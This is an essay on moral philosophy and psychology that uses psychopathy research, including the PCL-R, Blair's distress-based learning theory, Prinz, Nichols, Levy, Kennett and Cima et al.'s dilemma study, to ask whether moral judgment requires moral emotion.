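# Psychopathy as a test of whether moral knowledge needs moral emotion

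## Psychopathy, moral emotions and the argument that links them

Psychopathy is a personality construct that combines callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation of others with impulsive and antisocial conduct. It is a matter of degree. Psychologists study it mostly in prisons, partly because it helps them predict who will offend again. Philosophers became interested in it because people with high psychopathy scores can usually say which acts are wrong, yet clinicians describe them as feeling little guilt, fear or concern for anyone else. If both claims are right, these people might show whether someone can know right from wrong without moral feeling. Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan, in *Psychopathy* (2018), trace the philosophers' interest to about twenty years earlier, and find that some writers use these people to argue that morality rests on feeling, while others use them to argue that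 it rests on reason.

### Cleckley's patients and Hare's checklist

The modern picture of psychopathy comes from the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who published *The Mask of Sanity* in 1941. Cleckley worked at a state hospital in Georgia where, according to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the “Psychopath”*, about an eighth of his patients fitted no existing diagnosis. They talked normally, even pleasantly, and passed mental examinations, but their records showed that they could not lead normal lives. Cleckley thought this was because their emotions were impoverished, though their intellect was intact. He did not consider crime central to the condition, as he believed that many criminals were not psychopaths and that some psychopaths never committed a crime.

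Cleckley compared the typical patient to someone colour-blind. As Sackris explains in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, a colour-blind person judges distance and brightness as well as anyone, so the deficit shows only in tasks that depend on colour. Cleckley's patient "can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands", but cannot tell that anything is missing. In the passage, which Larsen (2020) quotes at length in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, beauty, love, horror and humour mean as little to the patient as good and evil, so the blindness Cleckley had in mind was not specifically moral. The comparison also leaves open whether moral knowledge needs moral emotion. A colour-blind driver knows that the top traffic light is red because everybody says so, but it is unclear whether this is knowledge of colour or only of what other people call red.

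Most research now relies on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare built partly on Cleckley's description. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case files and gives each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2 points, for a maximum of 40. Researchers in North America usually count a score of 30 or more as psychopathy; many in Europe use 25. Eighteen of the items fall into two factors, each with two facets, as Jurjako and his co-editors set out:

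| Facet | Items | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal (Factor 1) | Superficial charm; grandiose self-worth; pathological lying; manipulation | 8 |
| Affective (Factor 1) | Lack of remorse or guilt; shallow affect; callousness or lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility | 8 |
| Lifestyle (Factor 2) | Need for stimulation; parasitic lifestyle; no realistic long-term goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility | 10 |
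| Antisocial (Factor 2) | Poor behavioural controls; early behavioural problems; juvenile delinquency; revoked conditional release; criminal versatility | 10 |
| Neither factor | Promiscuous sexual behaviour; many short marital relationships | 4 |

A prisoner who scored zero on all four affective items could still reach 32 and count as a psychopath by the stricter cut-off. Real scores are less extreme but still vary. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) included 178 men who scored at or above 30, and their Factor 1 scores ranged from 8 to the maximum of 16. A group of "psychopathic offenders" (prisoners or forensic patients above a cut-off) may therefore include people whose remorse and empathy are weak but present.

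Criminality also counts for more in the PCL-R than it did for Cleckley, because Hare developed the checklist on prisoners. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 samples of ordinary adults and put prevalence at 4.5% across all instruments, but at only 1.2% with the PCL-R. In prisons, prevalence can reach 25%. Psychopathy differs from antisocial personality disorder, the nearest diagnosis in the DSM, American psychiatry's manual. In *Psychopathy and the DSM*, Crego and Widiger (2014) call the relationship between the two problematic.

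Researchers studying students or the general public seldom have files to read, so they use questionnaires in which people rate statements about themselves. These questionnaires differ a good deal. The Levenson scale has 26 items and the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised has 154, according to *The Relationship Between the Three Models of Emotional Intelligence and Psychopathy*, and one of the Inventory's two factors is "fearless dominance". Questionnaire scores are a poor substitute for PCL-R scores. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (2025), a review, cites work in which self-reported emotional and interpersonal traits shared less than 3% of their variance with clinicians' ratings of those traits. Results from "people with psychopathic traits", meaning community samples who filled in a questionnaire, may therefore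 not apply to psychopathic offenders.

### The terms of the dispute

Moral emotions are feelings about the interests of others or one's own wrongdoing, such as guilt, compassion and indignation. For example, a driver who scrapes a parked car may feel guilty even after seeing that nobody noticed.

Empathy comes in two main kinds. Affective empathy means feeling something that matches or responds to another person's emotion, as when a stranger's crying upsets a passer-by. Cognitive empathy means working out what another person thinks or feels, without necessarily sharing it, as when a swindler guesses that a widow is lonely. Radecki and colleagues add empathic concern, or caring how the other person fares. In their sample of 804 imprisoned men, those with higher Factor 1 scores reported less concern but no weaker tendency to take other people's point of view. This pattern fits the example of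 the swindler, but it is based on the men's descriptions of themselves.

A moral judgment here means sincerely taking an act to be right or wrong, not just reporting what others call wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of an unrepentant criminal who wants a shorter sentence and tells the court, in a remorseful voice, that he knows what he did was "wrong". Philosophers call this an "inverted commas" use of the word. Appreciation goes beyond knowing that an act is forbidden. It means understanding why the act is wrong and giving that weight. A clerk may know that company rules forbid a payment, but appreciate that it is wrong only after seeing whom it would cheat and letting that count.

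Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation with it, while externalists hold that it need not. Suppose someone says that giving to famine relief is a duty but feels no inclination to give. An internalist will suspect that she does not really believe it, while an externalist can accept that she does. Most internalists allow that stronger desires may outweigh the motivation, and that depression or weakness of will may remove it altogether. But they deny that there could be an "amoralist", a rational person who makes sincere moral judgments and is simply indifferent to them. Philosophers had debated the amoralist as a thought experiment, and psychopaths seemed to be possible real examples.

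The other division is between sentimentalism, which grounds moral judgment in feeling, and rationalism, which grounds it in reason. A sentimentalist traces the judgment that kicking a dog is wrong to pity for the dog or anger at the kicker, while a rationalist traces it to the recognition that the dog's pain is a reason not to kick it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* distinguishes several logically independent kinds of sentimentalism. Evidence about psychopathy bears on theories of what produces or makes up our moral judgments, and much less on whether moral facts depend on feeling.

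The two divisions are independent. An internalist can be a rationalist, for instance by holding that a moral belief can motivate people by itself.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The puzzle is easiest to see as a set of three claims, each with something going for it:

1. Psychopathic people make real moral judgments.
2. Psychopathic people lack moral emotions.
3. Real moral judgment requires moral emotions.

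Accepting any two of these means giving up the one that is left, and the main views differ over which to give up.

Sentimentalists usually deny that psychopathic people make real moral judgments. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that they only seem to understand morality, and that their moral concepts, if they have any, differ fundamentally from other people's. Sackris lists several writers with similar views, among them Victor Kumar, who credits psychopaths with "proto moral judgments". Someone who isn't a sentimentalist can also doubt these judgments. Michael Smith, also on Sackris's list, is an internalist, and an internalist can doubt a psychopathic person's moral judgments because they don't motivate that person, whatever the person feels.

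Others accept that psychopathic people make genuine moral judgments but deny that such judgments require moral emotion. On this view, a psychopathic person knows that fraud is wrong but does not care. Externalists can readily accept this, as can rationalists who treat moral judgments as ordinary beliefs. Some rationalists, however, agree with sentimentalists that psychopathic people have poor moral understanding, but attribute this to faulty reasoning rather than missing emotion. They deny both that moral judgment requires emotion and that psychopathic people make genuine moral judgments.

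Larsen argues that the remaining claim, that the emotions are missing, is exaggerated. Psychopathic people appear to have a lower fear response, for example, but still to feel fear, and several reviewers doubt that their emotional deficits are as large as the textbooks suggest. If psychopathic people have some moral emotion, even if less than others, the contradiction goes away. They might then judge as most people do, or differ slightly, in proportion to what they lack, which is Larsen's own hypothesis.

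One clear case of a person who makes real moral judgments with no moral emotion would refute the claim that the emotion is necessary. A group of people who lack both the judgments and the emotion would be much weaker evidence for the claim, because something else, such as poor reasoning, might explain why they fail to judge. It also matters which emotion is missing. Eggers (2022) points out in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* that the necessity claim concerns certain emotions, not emotion in general. A man who never feels guilt but is easily roused to indignation is a problem for a theory that requires guilt, but not for one that requires indignation.

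### Three ways judgment might need emotion

"Requires" is also ambiguous. It can mean that emotion is part of moral judgment, that people need emotion to learn to make moral judgments, or that they need it to act on those judgments. Evidence from an adult with psychopathy bears differently on each of these claims.

Prinz holds that emotion is part of moral judgment. On his account, believing that murder is wrong means having a lasting disposition to feel disapproval towards it. He imagines a woman named Mary who grows up alone without moral feelings and then reads the great moral philosophers. She learns that pointless killing breaks moral duties, but in Prinz's view she does not truly believe it is wrong until the idea of doing it disturbs her. Adults with psychopathy are a direct test of this theory because it depends on a person's present emotional make-up, not their childhood. The test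 is hard to run, however, because Prinz does not require a feeling every time someone voices a moral belief. A prisoner who calmly calls theft wrong in an interview therefore does not prove the theory right or wrong. A counterexample would have to be someone who sincerely thinks theft is wrong but would feel nothing on seeing it or doing it.

The psychologist James Blair argues that negative emotions teach a child what is bad, so a child who barely registers them never properly acquires moral rules. His explanation depends on what happened in childhood, decades before the adult is tested in a laboratory. It is therefore consistent with his account that someone who lost the relevant emotions at forty could keep the moral judgments they had formed earlier.

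Adults with brain damage are therefore a useful comparison. Alongside psychopaths, Eggers considers patients with injuries to the ventromedial cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, and patients with frontotemporal dementia. He finds that studies of all three groups describe what at least look like moral judgments, though sometimes unusual ones. If a patient had really lost their moral emotions but still made moral judgments, that would count against Prinz's view but not Blair's. Psychopathy could count against both, but only if the emotions were missing from early on. The PCL-R has an item for early behavioural problems, but a record of trouble at school is poor evidence of what a child felt.

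Suppose instead that people need emotion only to act on their moral judgments. The three claims then no longer conflict, because none of them makes the judgment itself depend on feeling, and an adult who judges correctly but behaves badly is what we would expect. The conflict returns only if we add internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgment brings some motivation, and also assume that this motivation requires moral emotion. It would then follow that a person without moral emotion makes no sincere moral judgments. Externalists reject the first premise. The second is also doubtful, since a person may keep a promise because they want the neighbours to think well of them, without feeling guilt or compassion.

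A criminal record cannot show what moral judgments a person makes either. As Eggers notes, conduct would reveal those judgments only if they always motivated people strongly enough to override their other motives, and hardly any philosopher now believes that. Researchers have to examine the judgments themselves, and they need a way to tell whether someone is making a moral judgment or only repeating one.

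The test used most in this debate is the moral–conventional task, which grew out of work by the psychologist Elliot Turiel. From about the age of three, children treat harmful acts as wrong whatever an authority says, and breaches of custom as wrong only because there is a rule. They usually say it would be all right to talk in class without raising a hand if the teacher allowed it, but not to hit another child even if the teacher allowed that. In 1995 Blair reported that psychopathic offenders did not make this distinction, and many philosophers concluded that such people make no real moral judgments.

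## The view that psychopaths say moral words without making moral judgments

Blair expected the result he reported in 1995 because his theory of how children come to regard hitting as bad implied that people with psychopathy never learn this properly. Several other writers also hold that a prisoner who tells a psychologist "assault is wrong" may be saying something true without making a moral judgment, though they disagree about whether the cause is missing emotion or faulty reasoning.

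### From a victim's distress to a moral rule

Blair took his idea from animal behaviour. In many social species an attacker stops when its opponent submits, as when a dog rolls over and shows its throat. Blair proposed that humans have a comparable system, the violence inhibition mechanism, which responds to sad and frightened faces. *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality*, by Blair, Marsh and colleagues, describes how another person's distress draws an onlooker's attention, arouses the body, and triggers a threat response in the brainstem that usually makes the onlooker freeze. A boy who is hitting his brother therefore pauses when the brother starts to cry. He does not have to understand why his brother is crying or have a concept of fairness, because the mechanism responds to signs of distress in any context.

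This response begins as a reflex, and conditioning adds the moral part. Each time the boy hits someone, or watches another child do it, the act and the victim's distress occur together. Eventually the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant, even with no victim in sight. On Blair's account, this acquired aversion is why the child regards hitting as bad. It also suggests why a teacher's permission makes no difference to his judgment, since the other child would still cry.

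Blair explains in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual* that a smack from a parent would not teach the same lesson. Conditioning links the unpleasant event to whatever best predicts it. Smacks often come late, and only when an adult is around to give them, so the child learns to be wary of the adult. The victim's distress, by contrast, comes with the act itself. A 1985 experiment by the psychologist Judith Smetana fits this emphasis on distress. She described acts to young children using a nonsense word. The children treated "doing dool" as a moral offence when it had made another child cry, but as a breach of convention when the teacher had told the person off for it.

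A child who barely reacts to sad and frightened faces gets little of this training. Blair traces the weak reaction to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps people associate things with reward and punishment. Such a child can still learn that adults forbid both hitting and talking in class, but will see little difference in kind between the two rules. As evidence, Blair cites a 1997 study by Wootton and colleagues, in which warm parenting that appeals to the child's empathy was associated with less antisocial behaviour in most children, but not in those with the emotional traits of psychopathy. The theory predicts this, but parents also adapt their methods to their child, so the finding may have other explanations.

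The philosopher Shaun Nichols found a gap in the theory. Aversion may explain why people find things bad, but judging them wrong seems to require something else. A child who saw frightened faces all around during an earthquake would come to find earthquakes horrible, but nobody thinks that an earthquake does wrong. Nichols also objected that the mechanism did not explain how people think about conventions.

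Blair and colleagues responded with a more complicated model. The amygdala still links acts to distress, but a region of the frontal cortex draws on what a person has learned when choosing between actions. A separate system deals with conventions and depends on anger. For example, talking in class seems bad because the teacher will be angry, and it stops seeming bad once the teacher allows it. They also give "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe or intend, a role in moral reasoning, though they don't think children need it to acquire the basic aversion. This may help explain why people judge earthquakes bad but not wrong, since earthquakes have no intentions. But it also means that feeling alone no longer explains how people tell the wrong from the merely bad.

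Larsen worries instead that negative emotions do not reliably push people towards good conduct. A child may join in bullying because he is afraid of being the next victim, and someone may give up meat out of a positive concern for the environment. So even if psychopathic people have weak negative emotions, it doesn't follow that their moral learning fails in every area.

### What Mary does not believe

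Prinz goes further than Blair and makes emotion part of moral belief. He illustrates this with a story about Mary, who can say from her reading what Kant would forbid and how a utilitarian would add up the consequences. But on his account, she does not yet believe that any act is wrong. The story resembles Frank Jackson's better-known thought experiment about a scientist, also called Mary, who knows all the physics of colour but has never left a black-and-white room. Jackson's Mary seems to learn something new when she first sees red.

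Prinz thinks that psychopathic people are in much the same position as his Mary, and he traces this to their shallow emotions. They feel little fear, so punishment has little effect on them, and little sadness, so a parent's withdrawal of affection doesn't move them either. Their guilt and moral anger are also weak, and on his theory these emotions make up moral judgments. Empathy plays no special part in this explanation. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett, in a review of the collection *Being Amoral*, notes that Prinz is unusual among sentimentalists in being sceptical about empathy.

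Someone who thinks moral knowledge can come from books will say that Mary knows killing is wrong but doesn't mind it. Her story therefore illustrates Prinz's theory more than it supports it, and he needs other evidence, some of which Larsen describes. Brain regions associated with emotion are active when people make moral judgments, and people often judge first and look for reasons afterwards. When Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked whether it was wrong to cook and eat human flesh that had been donated for research and then discarded, participants generally said yes but struggled to explain why. Some insisted they knew it was wrong even though they couldn't give a reason.

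This suggests that a feeling can be enough to produce a moral verdict, but it does not show that the feeling is necessary. Eggers argues that the evidence establishes neither claim, and that even both together would not show that emotions make up moral judgments. Two things can always occur together without one being part of the other, as lightning and thunder do. This is why psychopathy matters so much to Prinz's case. Studies of ordinary people show feeling and judgment together, whereas studies of psychopathic people might show what happens to the judgment when the feeling is missing.

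### Nichols's argument against rationalism

Nichols made the best-known argument from psychopathy against moral rationalism in a 2002 article. As Reichlin explains, Nichols attacks rationalism as both a conceptual and an empirical claim. The conceptual claim is that a moral requirement is, by definition, a reason for any rational person to act. The empirical claim is that people's moral judgments come from their capacity to reason.

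Nichols challenged the conceptual claim by asking people without philosophical training about a psychopathic killer who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Most said that the man really understood that it was wrong. If the concept of a moral requirement guaranteed a reason that a rational person could not ignore, they should have found the description odd.

Nichols argues against the empirical claim by elimination. Psychopathic offenders do badly on the moral–conventional task. They seem to reason normally but respond weakly to other people's suffering, so he concludes that normal moral judgment depends on an emotional capacity.

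The survey is in some tension with the second argument, because the people surveyed credit the killer with moral understanding and the argument implies that his understanding is defective. Nichols can accept both, because people may be wrong about real psychopaths even though their answers show what their concept of morality allows. But only the argument by elimination supports the view that psychopathic people fall short of moral judgment.

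In Nichols's own theory, moral judgment depends on a body of rules, including rules against harm, and on an emotional mechanism of concern that gives some of those rules their special force. This explains why an earthquake, which causes distress but breaks no rule, is not judged morally wrong. It also implies that the psychopathic person's deficit is only partial, because someone without concern could still have the rules. In his 2004 book, Nichols extended the idea to imaginary Martians who are perfectly rational but have different emotions. They would probably not share our moral norms and, according to a review on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he thinks they would be making no intellectual mistake.

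### Inverted commas and the law of insanity

Those who think psychopathic people make no moral judgments usually explain their calling something wrong as an "inverted commas" use of moral words, which the philosopher R. M. Hare (not Robert Hare, who developed the psychopathy checklist) described in 1952. A person who speaks this way need not be lying. For example, a guide with no religion can truthfully and helpfully tell visitors that it is a "sin" to wear shoes in the shrine, without expressing a religious belief.

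An interpreter can put inverted commas around the moral words in anything a psychopathic prisoner says about murder, and so deny that he is making a moral judgment. Nothing the prisoner says can then count against the view. Zarpentine, a critic of moral rationalism, objects that anyone who does this is making a claim about the concept of moral judgment, and that ordinary people, who share the concept, do credit psychopaths with moral judgments.

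Levy (2013) says in *Psychopaths and blame* that psychopathic people do not believe, in the most ordinary sense of "believe", the moral claims they voice. His view is simpler than that of internalists, who argue from missing motivation. He predicts that a prisoner who was asked the right questions, and who had nothing to gain from making a good impression, would deny that some of the rules were binding on him. Evidence could overturn this view, although the prediction is hard to test on people who are hoping for parole.

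The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has looked for a test that does not depend on what prisoners say, because the issue matters for criminal law. Under the older English rule, from the M'Naghten case of 1843, courts consider whether a mentally disordered defendant knew that the act was wrong. Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, they consider instead whether the defendant had "substantial capacity" to "appreciate" that it was wrong or criminal. Sinnott-Armstrong points out in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* that neither statutes nor court decisions explain very clearly what "appreciate" means.

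Sinnott-Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses their character, and he thinks psychopathic people are plainly responsible in this sense. They are accountable for it only if blame and punishment are appropriate, which requires an ability to recognise reasons and act on them. He doubts that psychopathic people recognise moral reasons. He proposes that appreciating wrongness involves an implicit moral attitude, an automatic negative response to wrongdoing, and he cites a priming experiment in which prisoners with high psychopathy scores showed little or no such response. He concludes that they use moral words only in an inverted-commas sense, without making moral judgments of their own, and that they lack the appreciation of wrongness that responsibility requires under the insanity defence.

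The missing automatic response may not show that moral judgment is missing too. Sinnott-Armstrong models implicit moral attitudes on implicit bias, where many people who sincerely believe in racial equality have automatic reactions that conflict with that belief. But nobody would normally say that these people believe in "equality" only in inverted commas. If people can hold a belief despite a contrary reaction, they can presumably hold one without a supporting reaction. His evidence may show that psychopathic people fail to appreciate wrongness, which is all the legal argument needs, but leave open whether they know about it.

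The law is another obstacle, because the Model Penal Code excludes any abnormality "manifested only by repeated criminal or otherwise antisocial conduct". A defence lawyer would therefore need evidence of a deficit that is independent of the client's record, and a laboratory measure of moral attitudes might provide some. Sinnott-Armstrong would have these offenders found not guilty by reason of insanity, or under a similar doctrine, and then confined in secure facilities for treatment and management rather than released.

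In Kennett's account of the collection, David Shoemaker argues that psychopathic people understand morality only as a set of rules, and that this is enough for criminal responsibility but not for moral responsibility. On his view, the state may punish someone if the threat of prison can deter them. Kennett once found this attractive but now thinks it is mistaken, because courts care about a defendant's state of mind and plausibly require some moral understanding as well as knowledge of the rules.

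### Levy on persons and harm

Levy calls his main argument the "argument from content", and he intends it to hold even if psychopathic people do know what morality requires. He says that how much we should blame someone depends on the moral content of what they did, that is, what they intended and which facts they knew about and treated as possibly relevant. An act has the most moral content when the agent responds to moral reasons, less when the agent is aware of them but ignores them, and the least when the agent does not register them.

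Levy compares the psychopathic person to an anthropologist living in a foreign community. She knows its rules but does not regard them as binding on her, and stops following them when she leaves. If she breaks one, she isn't defying morality as she sees it. (Levy sets aside her moral reason not to upset her hosts, because a psychopathic person has no equivalent.) Levy then imagines a psychopathic person in a slave-owning society who breaks a local rule by not helping to hunt down someone who has escaped. We would not blame him for this. But Levy argues that, from the psychopathic person's own point of view, breaking that rule is no different from breaking a rule against assault, because in both cases he disregards something that other people take seriously and he does not.

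Levy disagrees here with Matthew Talbert, another contributor to the collection that Kennett reviews. Talbert thinks that treating another person's welfare as worthless is itself a form of ill will, and that resentment is a fitting response even if the offender could not have understood the moral objection. Both agree that the offender gives the victim's suffering no moral weight, but they disagree about whether his blindness to its moral weight makes his conduct worse or partly excuses it.

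Levy also argues that a psychopathic killer can intend harm but cannot intend the harm that only a person can suffer, even when his victim is a person. He accepts a familiar account on which persons are beings who think of themselves as continuing through time and have plans for their lives. Killing a person is worse than killing most animals because it ends those plans. To intend that kind of harm, someone has to understand what it is to have such a life, and Levy holds that the psychopath does not. Similarly, a man who cannot read may burn the only copy of a poem to keep warm without intending to destroy a poem.

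Levy thinks psychopathic people lack this understanding because they are poor at "mental time travel", the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future from the inside. He mentions a prisoner who planned to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect but was qualified for none of these. He also quotes a man who felt no worse about the people he had hurt than about squashing a bug.

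The other evidence is fairly thin. Two studies found that psychopathic or antisocial offenders remembered emotional material poorly, but Levy concedes that weak emotion, rather than a memory problem, might explain this. A third study found that people who feel stuck in the present recall less of their own lives and report more callous and manipulative traits, but it did not study psychopaths. Levy also allows that some psychopathic people, such as those who succeed in business, plan competently and may deserve more blame. This exception could be large. A swindler who courts a widow for months has to keep track of what she hopes for and how she imagines her future. Manipulation and the lack of realistic goals are separate items on the PCL-R, in different factors, so a high scorer may be manipulative without lacking realistic goals.

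### The rationalist version

An inability to imagine the future is not obviously a defect of feeling, and rationalists think the same is true of many of the psychopath's other problems. They dispute a premise that the sentimentalist arguments share, that nothing is wrong with the psychopath's reason.

Zarpentine is replying to Michael Smith, who holds that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or "practically irrational". Smith also expects fully rational people to converge on the same basic desires, which would turn moral requirements into requirements of reason. Zarpentine thinks psychopathic people are counterexamples, since they seem rational and yet do not want what the rest of us want. Smith could accuse such a person of intellectual arrogance for sticking to an opinion that almost everybody rejects without being able to say why other people's opinions should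 count for less. Zarpentine replies that this assumes rational people would agree. He adds, following Richard Rorty, that past moral progress on matters such as slavery may owe more to sad stories than to reasoning. His whole argument fails if psychopathic people are in fact irrational.

There is some reason to think that psychopaths reason poorly about what to do. Kennett mentions a man who beat a service station attendant unconscious to avoid the inconvenience of going home for his wallet. This was cruel, but it was also a poor way to save himself trouble. In *Moral unreason*, Maibom (2005) argues that practical reason is impaired in psychopathy, and that rationalists can therefore explain the moral deficits as well as sentimentalists can. In laboratory tasks, psychopathic offenders tend to miss information outside their immediate focus and find it hard to shift their attention. They are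 also slow to abandon a rewarded response after it starts to bring a penalty. Maibom suggests that someone fixed on a goal in this way loses sight of everything else, including the victim's welfare and the rules against harming people.

Kennett made a stronger claim in a 2002 article, that psychopathic people do not properly understand what it is to have an end, or what reasons an end gives them. The prisoner with four careers in mind would be an example, because someone who really aimed to become a surgeon would see that this gave him a reason to study. In *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* (2006), Kennett concludes that rationalism is compatible with the evidence others have brought against it. Montello (2011), in *Rational Requirements for Moral Motivation*, also argues that emotional deficits are not enough to explain the psychopath's failures, and points to problems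 with language, attention and impulse control.

The rationalist version relies on deficits that seem either too small or too common. Psychopathic people's decision-making is not generally impaired, which makes Kennett's claim look too broad. Maibom's narrower claim is easier to defend, but plenty of people are inattentive and impulsive without being callous. A distracted driver who hits a cyclist is usually horrified when he realises what he has done. Narrow attention might explain why a psychopathic man overlooks his victim's pain during a robbery, but it doesn't explain why he is still indifferent when someone describes it to him a year later.

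Some of the evidence also does not clearly favour either side. Psychopaths' weak fear seems to support the sentimentalists, because fear is an emotion. But people need fear to make sensible decisions, so the same finding could support the rationalists, and few sentimentalists would want to base morality on fear.

### The comparison with autism

Kennett's 2002 article offers a way to separate the two explanations. She reasoned that if morality depended on empathy, autistic people, whom psychologists often described as lacking it, should have trouble being moral. Yet many autistic people are conscientious, dislike unfairness and try hard to do the right thing, even when they find others hard to read. On Kennett's broadly Kantian explanation, a concern to act on reasons makes someone a moral agent, and a person with this concern can work out what consideration for others requires without sensing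 it directly. Psychopathic people are often good at reading others but lack this concern.

Blair had already tested autistic children on the moral–conventional task in 1996. He expected them to do well, because the violence inhibition mechanism requires only a response to signs of distress, not an understanding of other minds. Blair and colleagues report that the children did pass, despite the difficulty autistic people have with theory of mind. Blair concluded that children can learn the difference between harm and breach of custom without being good at working out what others think. Nichols also uses these results, since they make it unlikely that psychopathic offenders fail the task because they have trouble taking other people's perspective.

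Sentimentalists reply that Kennett treats empathy as one thing. The difficulties she had in mind in autistic people are mostly with cognitive empathy. An autistic man may fail to notice that a friend is upset but be upset himself once told. In 1999 Blair reported that autistic children, like other children, showed stronger bodily responses to pictures of people in distress than to neutral pictures. Psychopaths seem to show the opposite pattern, with cognitive empathy largely intact and affective empathy weak. If so, sentimentalists who stress affective empathy should expect moral concern in autistic people but not in psychopaths.

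Cognitive empathy does make a difference, as a vignette by Margaret Dewey shows. A man hears a baby he does not know crying in a park and checks its nappy in case it has hurt itself. Most people think this deeply inappropriate, because they imagine how the baby's carer would react to finding a stranger there. Autistic people tend to have difficulty seeing the problem. Blair and colleagues suggest that autistic people fail to represent the carer's false belief that the stranger might mean harm, and so do not expect the carer to be angry. But the man in the story is concerned for the baby, and has only missed a social convention that depends on what other people might think.

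This reply is a good one, and it means that autistic people are not a clear example of moral concern without affective empathy. But Kennett fairly complains in her review that "empathy" can become the label for whatever psychopaths lack, in which case it explains nothing. To avoid this, sentimentalists have to say which kind of empathy they mean and measure it separately from moral conduct, as Blair's work on responses to distress tries to do. Kennett's idea that people can reach moral conclusions by reflection also still has some merit. An autistic person who feels for others but often misreads them may rely on explicit principles more than most people do, and the feeling alone would not tell them what to do.

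Kantians can give feeling a role in morality. Kennett points out that Kant himself thought we have an indirect duty to cultivate compassion, because it can move us to do what the thought of duty alone would not. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, goes further. He thinks rationalists should stop looking for a purely rational defect in psychopathy and accept that feelings are involved in responding to reasons. He draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients with frontal brain damage kept their intelligence but lost normal emotional reactions and made disastrous decisions. Tovar-Bohórquez (2026), in *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths*, also combines reason and feeling, proposing a single "cognitive-affective structure" that organises a person's sensitivity to norms. If Coates is right, a lack of emotion would itself be a failure to respond to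 reasons, and finding that lack in psychopathic people would no longer count against rationalism.

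## The view that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care

Blair, Prinz, Kennett and Maibom all think that something goes wrong in psychopathic people's moral judgment, though they disagree about what. On a simpler view, the prisoner who says that assault is wrong knows it as well as anyone, and differs from other people only in that the knowledge does not move him. If this is right, it counts against both internalism and the theory that emotion is part of moral judgment.

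### Dilemmas in a Dutch forensic hospital

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave this view its slogan in the title of their 2010 paper, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They tested 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a forensic psychiatric centre in the Netherlands, along with 35 healthy men with no convictions. Each man read 21 short dilemmas and answered yes or no when asked whether he would do the harmful act described. Seven dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The other 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. Both acts kill one person to save five, but most people find the push much worse.

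Other researchers had already given these dilemmas to patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, whose emotions are blunted. The patients were more willing than other people to accept harming someone personally to save more lives. If blunted emotion was the reason, psychopathic offenders should be more willing too. The dilemmas also have no official answer, so a prisoner cannot answer them by reciting a rule.

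All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and the groups did not differ reliably on either kind. Cima and colleagues divided the personal dilemmas into three where the harm benefited the person doing it and 11 where it benefited others. All three groups were more willing to harm for the sake of others. Again the groups did not differ reliably, even in cases where the victim would die anyway, such as a baby whose crying will lead enemy soldiers to everyone in a bunker. Among the 15 offenders with separate factor scores, Factor 1 had almost no correlation (−0.02) with the share of personal harms they accepted. The men also rated the importance of rules such as keeping promises and not stealing, and the psychopathic group's ratings were only slightly lower than those of the other groups.

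To confirm that the psychopathic men's emotions were blunted, the researchers gave all three groups a standard stress test. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the two comparison groups but not in the psychopathic one. The researchers concluded that people do not need normal emotional processing to make moral judgments of this kind, and that psychopathic people understand right and wrong but do not care about it. They suggest that emotion may come after the judgment and help turn it into action, or that it may change how bad an act seems without determining whether people judge it wrong.

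The main weakness of Cima and colleagues' study is its small psychopathic group. With 14 men in that group and 35 controls, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, enough to put the average psychopathic offender above roughly four in five controls. It would miss a difference half that size about two times in three. There are also signs of a difference in the expected direction, as the psychopathic men said yes more often than either other group on eight of the 11 dilemmas about helping others, and on four of these the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. Cima and colleagues discount this because answers varied so much. But the degrees of freedom they report suggest that they compared averages for 14 dilemmas, not the answers of 72 people. The share of people who say yes ranges from almost none to almost all depending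 on the dilemma, and that spread would hide all but a very large difference between groups. Pooled results from many studies are a better guide than any one sample this small.

It is also hard to tell how psychopathic the men were. The cut-off was a PCL-R score of 26, and the paper reports a group average of 27.1 with a standard deviation of 8.6. Those two figures cannot both be right if everyone in the group scored at least 26, because the standard deviation could then be no more than about 4. If the average is correct, many of the men scored below the North American cut-off of 30 for psychopathy.

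The experiment's one positive result is that the psychopathic men, like other people, distinguished between pushing someone and flipping a switch. This counts against the idea that people with blunted emotions would see no difference. But Cima and colleagues allow that the men may have kept enough emotion, or the right kind, to make the distinction. The experiment also did not measure whether the men cared, so the evidence that they did not is mostly the diagnosis itself. A flat response to the stress test shows that a man is calm under scrutiny, not that he is indifferent to a victim, because the test involves speaking and doing arithmetic in front of an audience.

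### Judging an act and choosing it

Another problem with the question "Would you X?" is that it asks people to predict what they would do. A man may think it wrong to push someone off a bridge yet admit that he would do it. The study best known for showing that psychopathic people's moral judgment is intact therefore did not quite test it.

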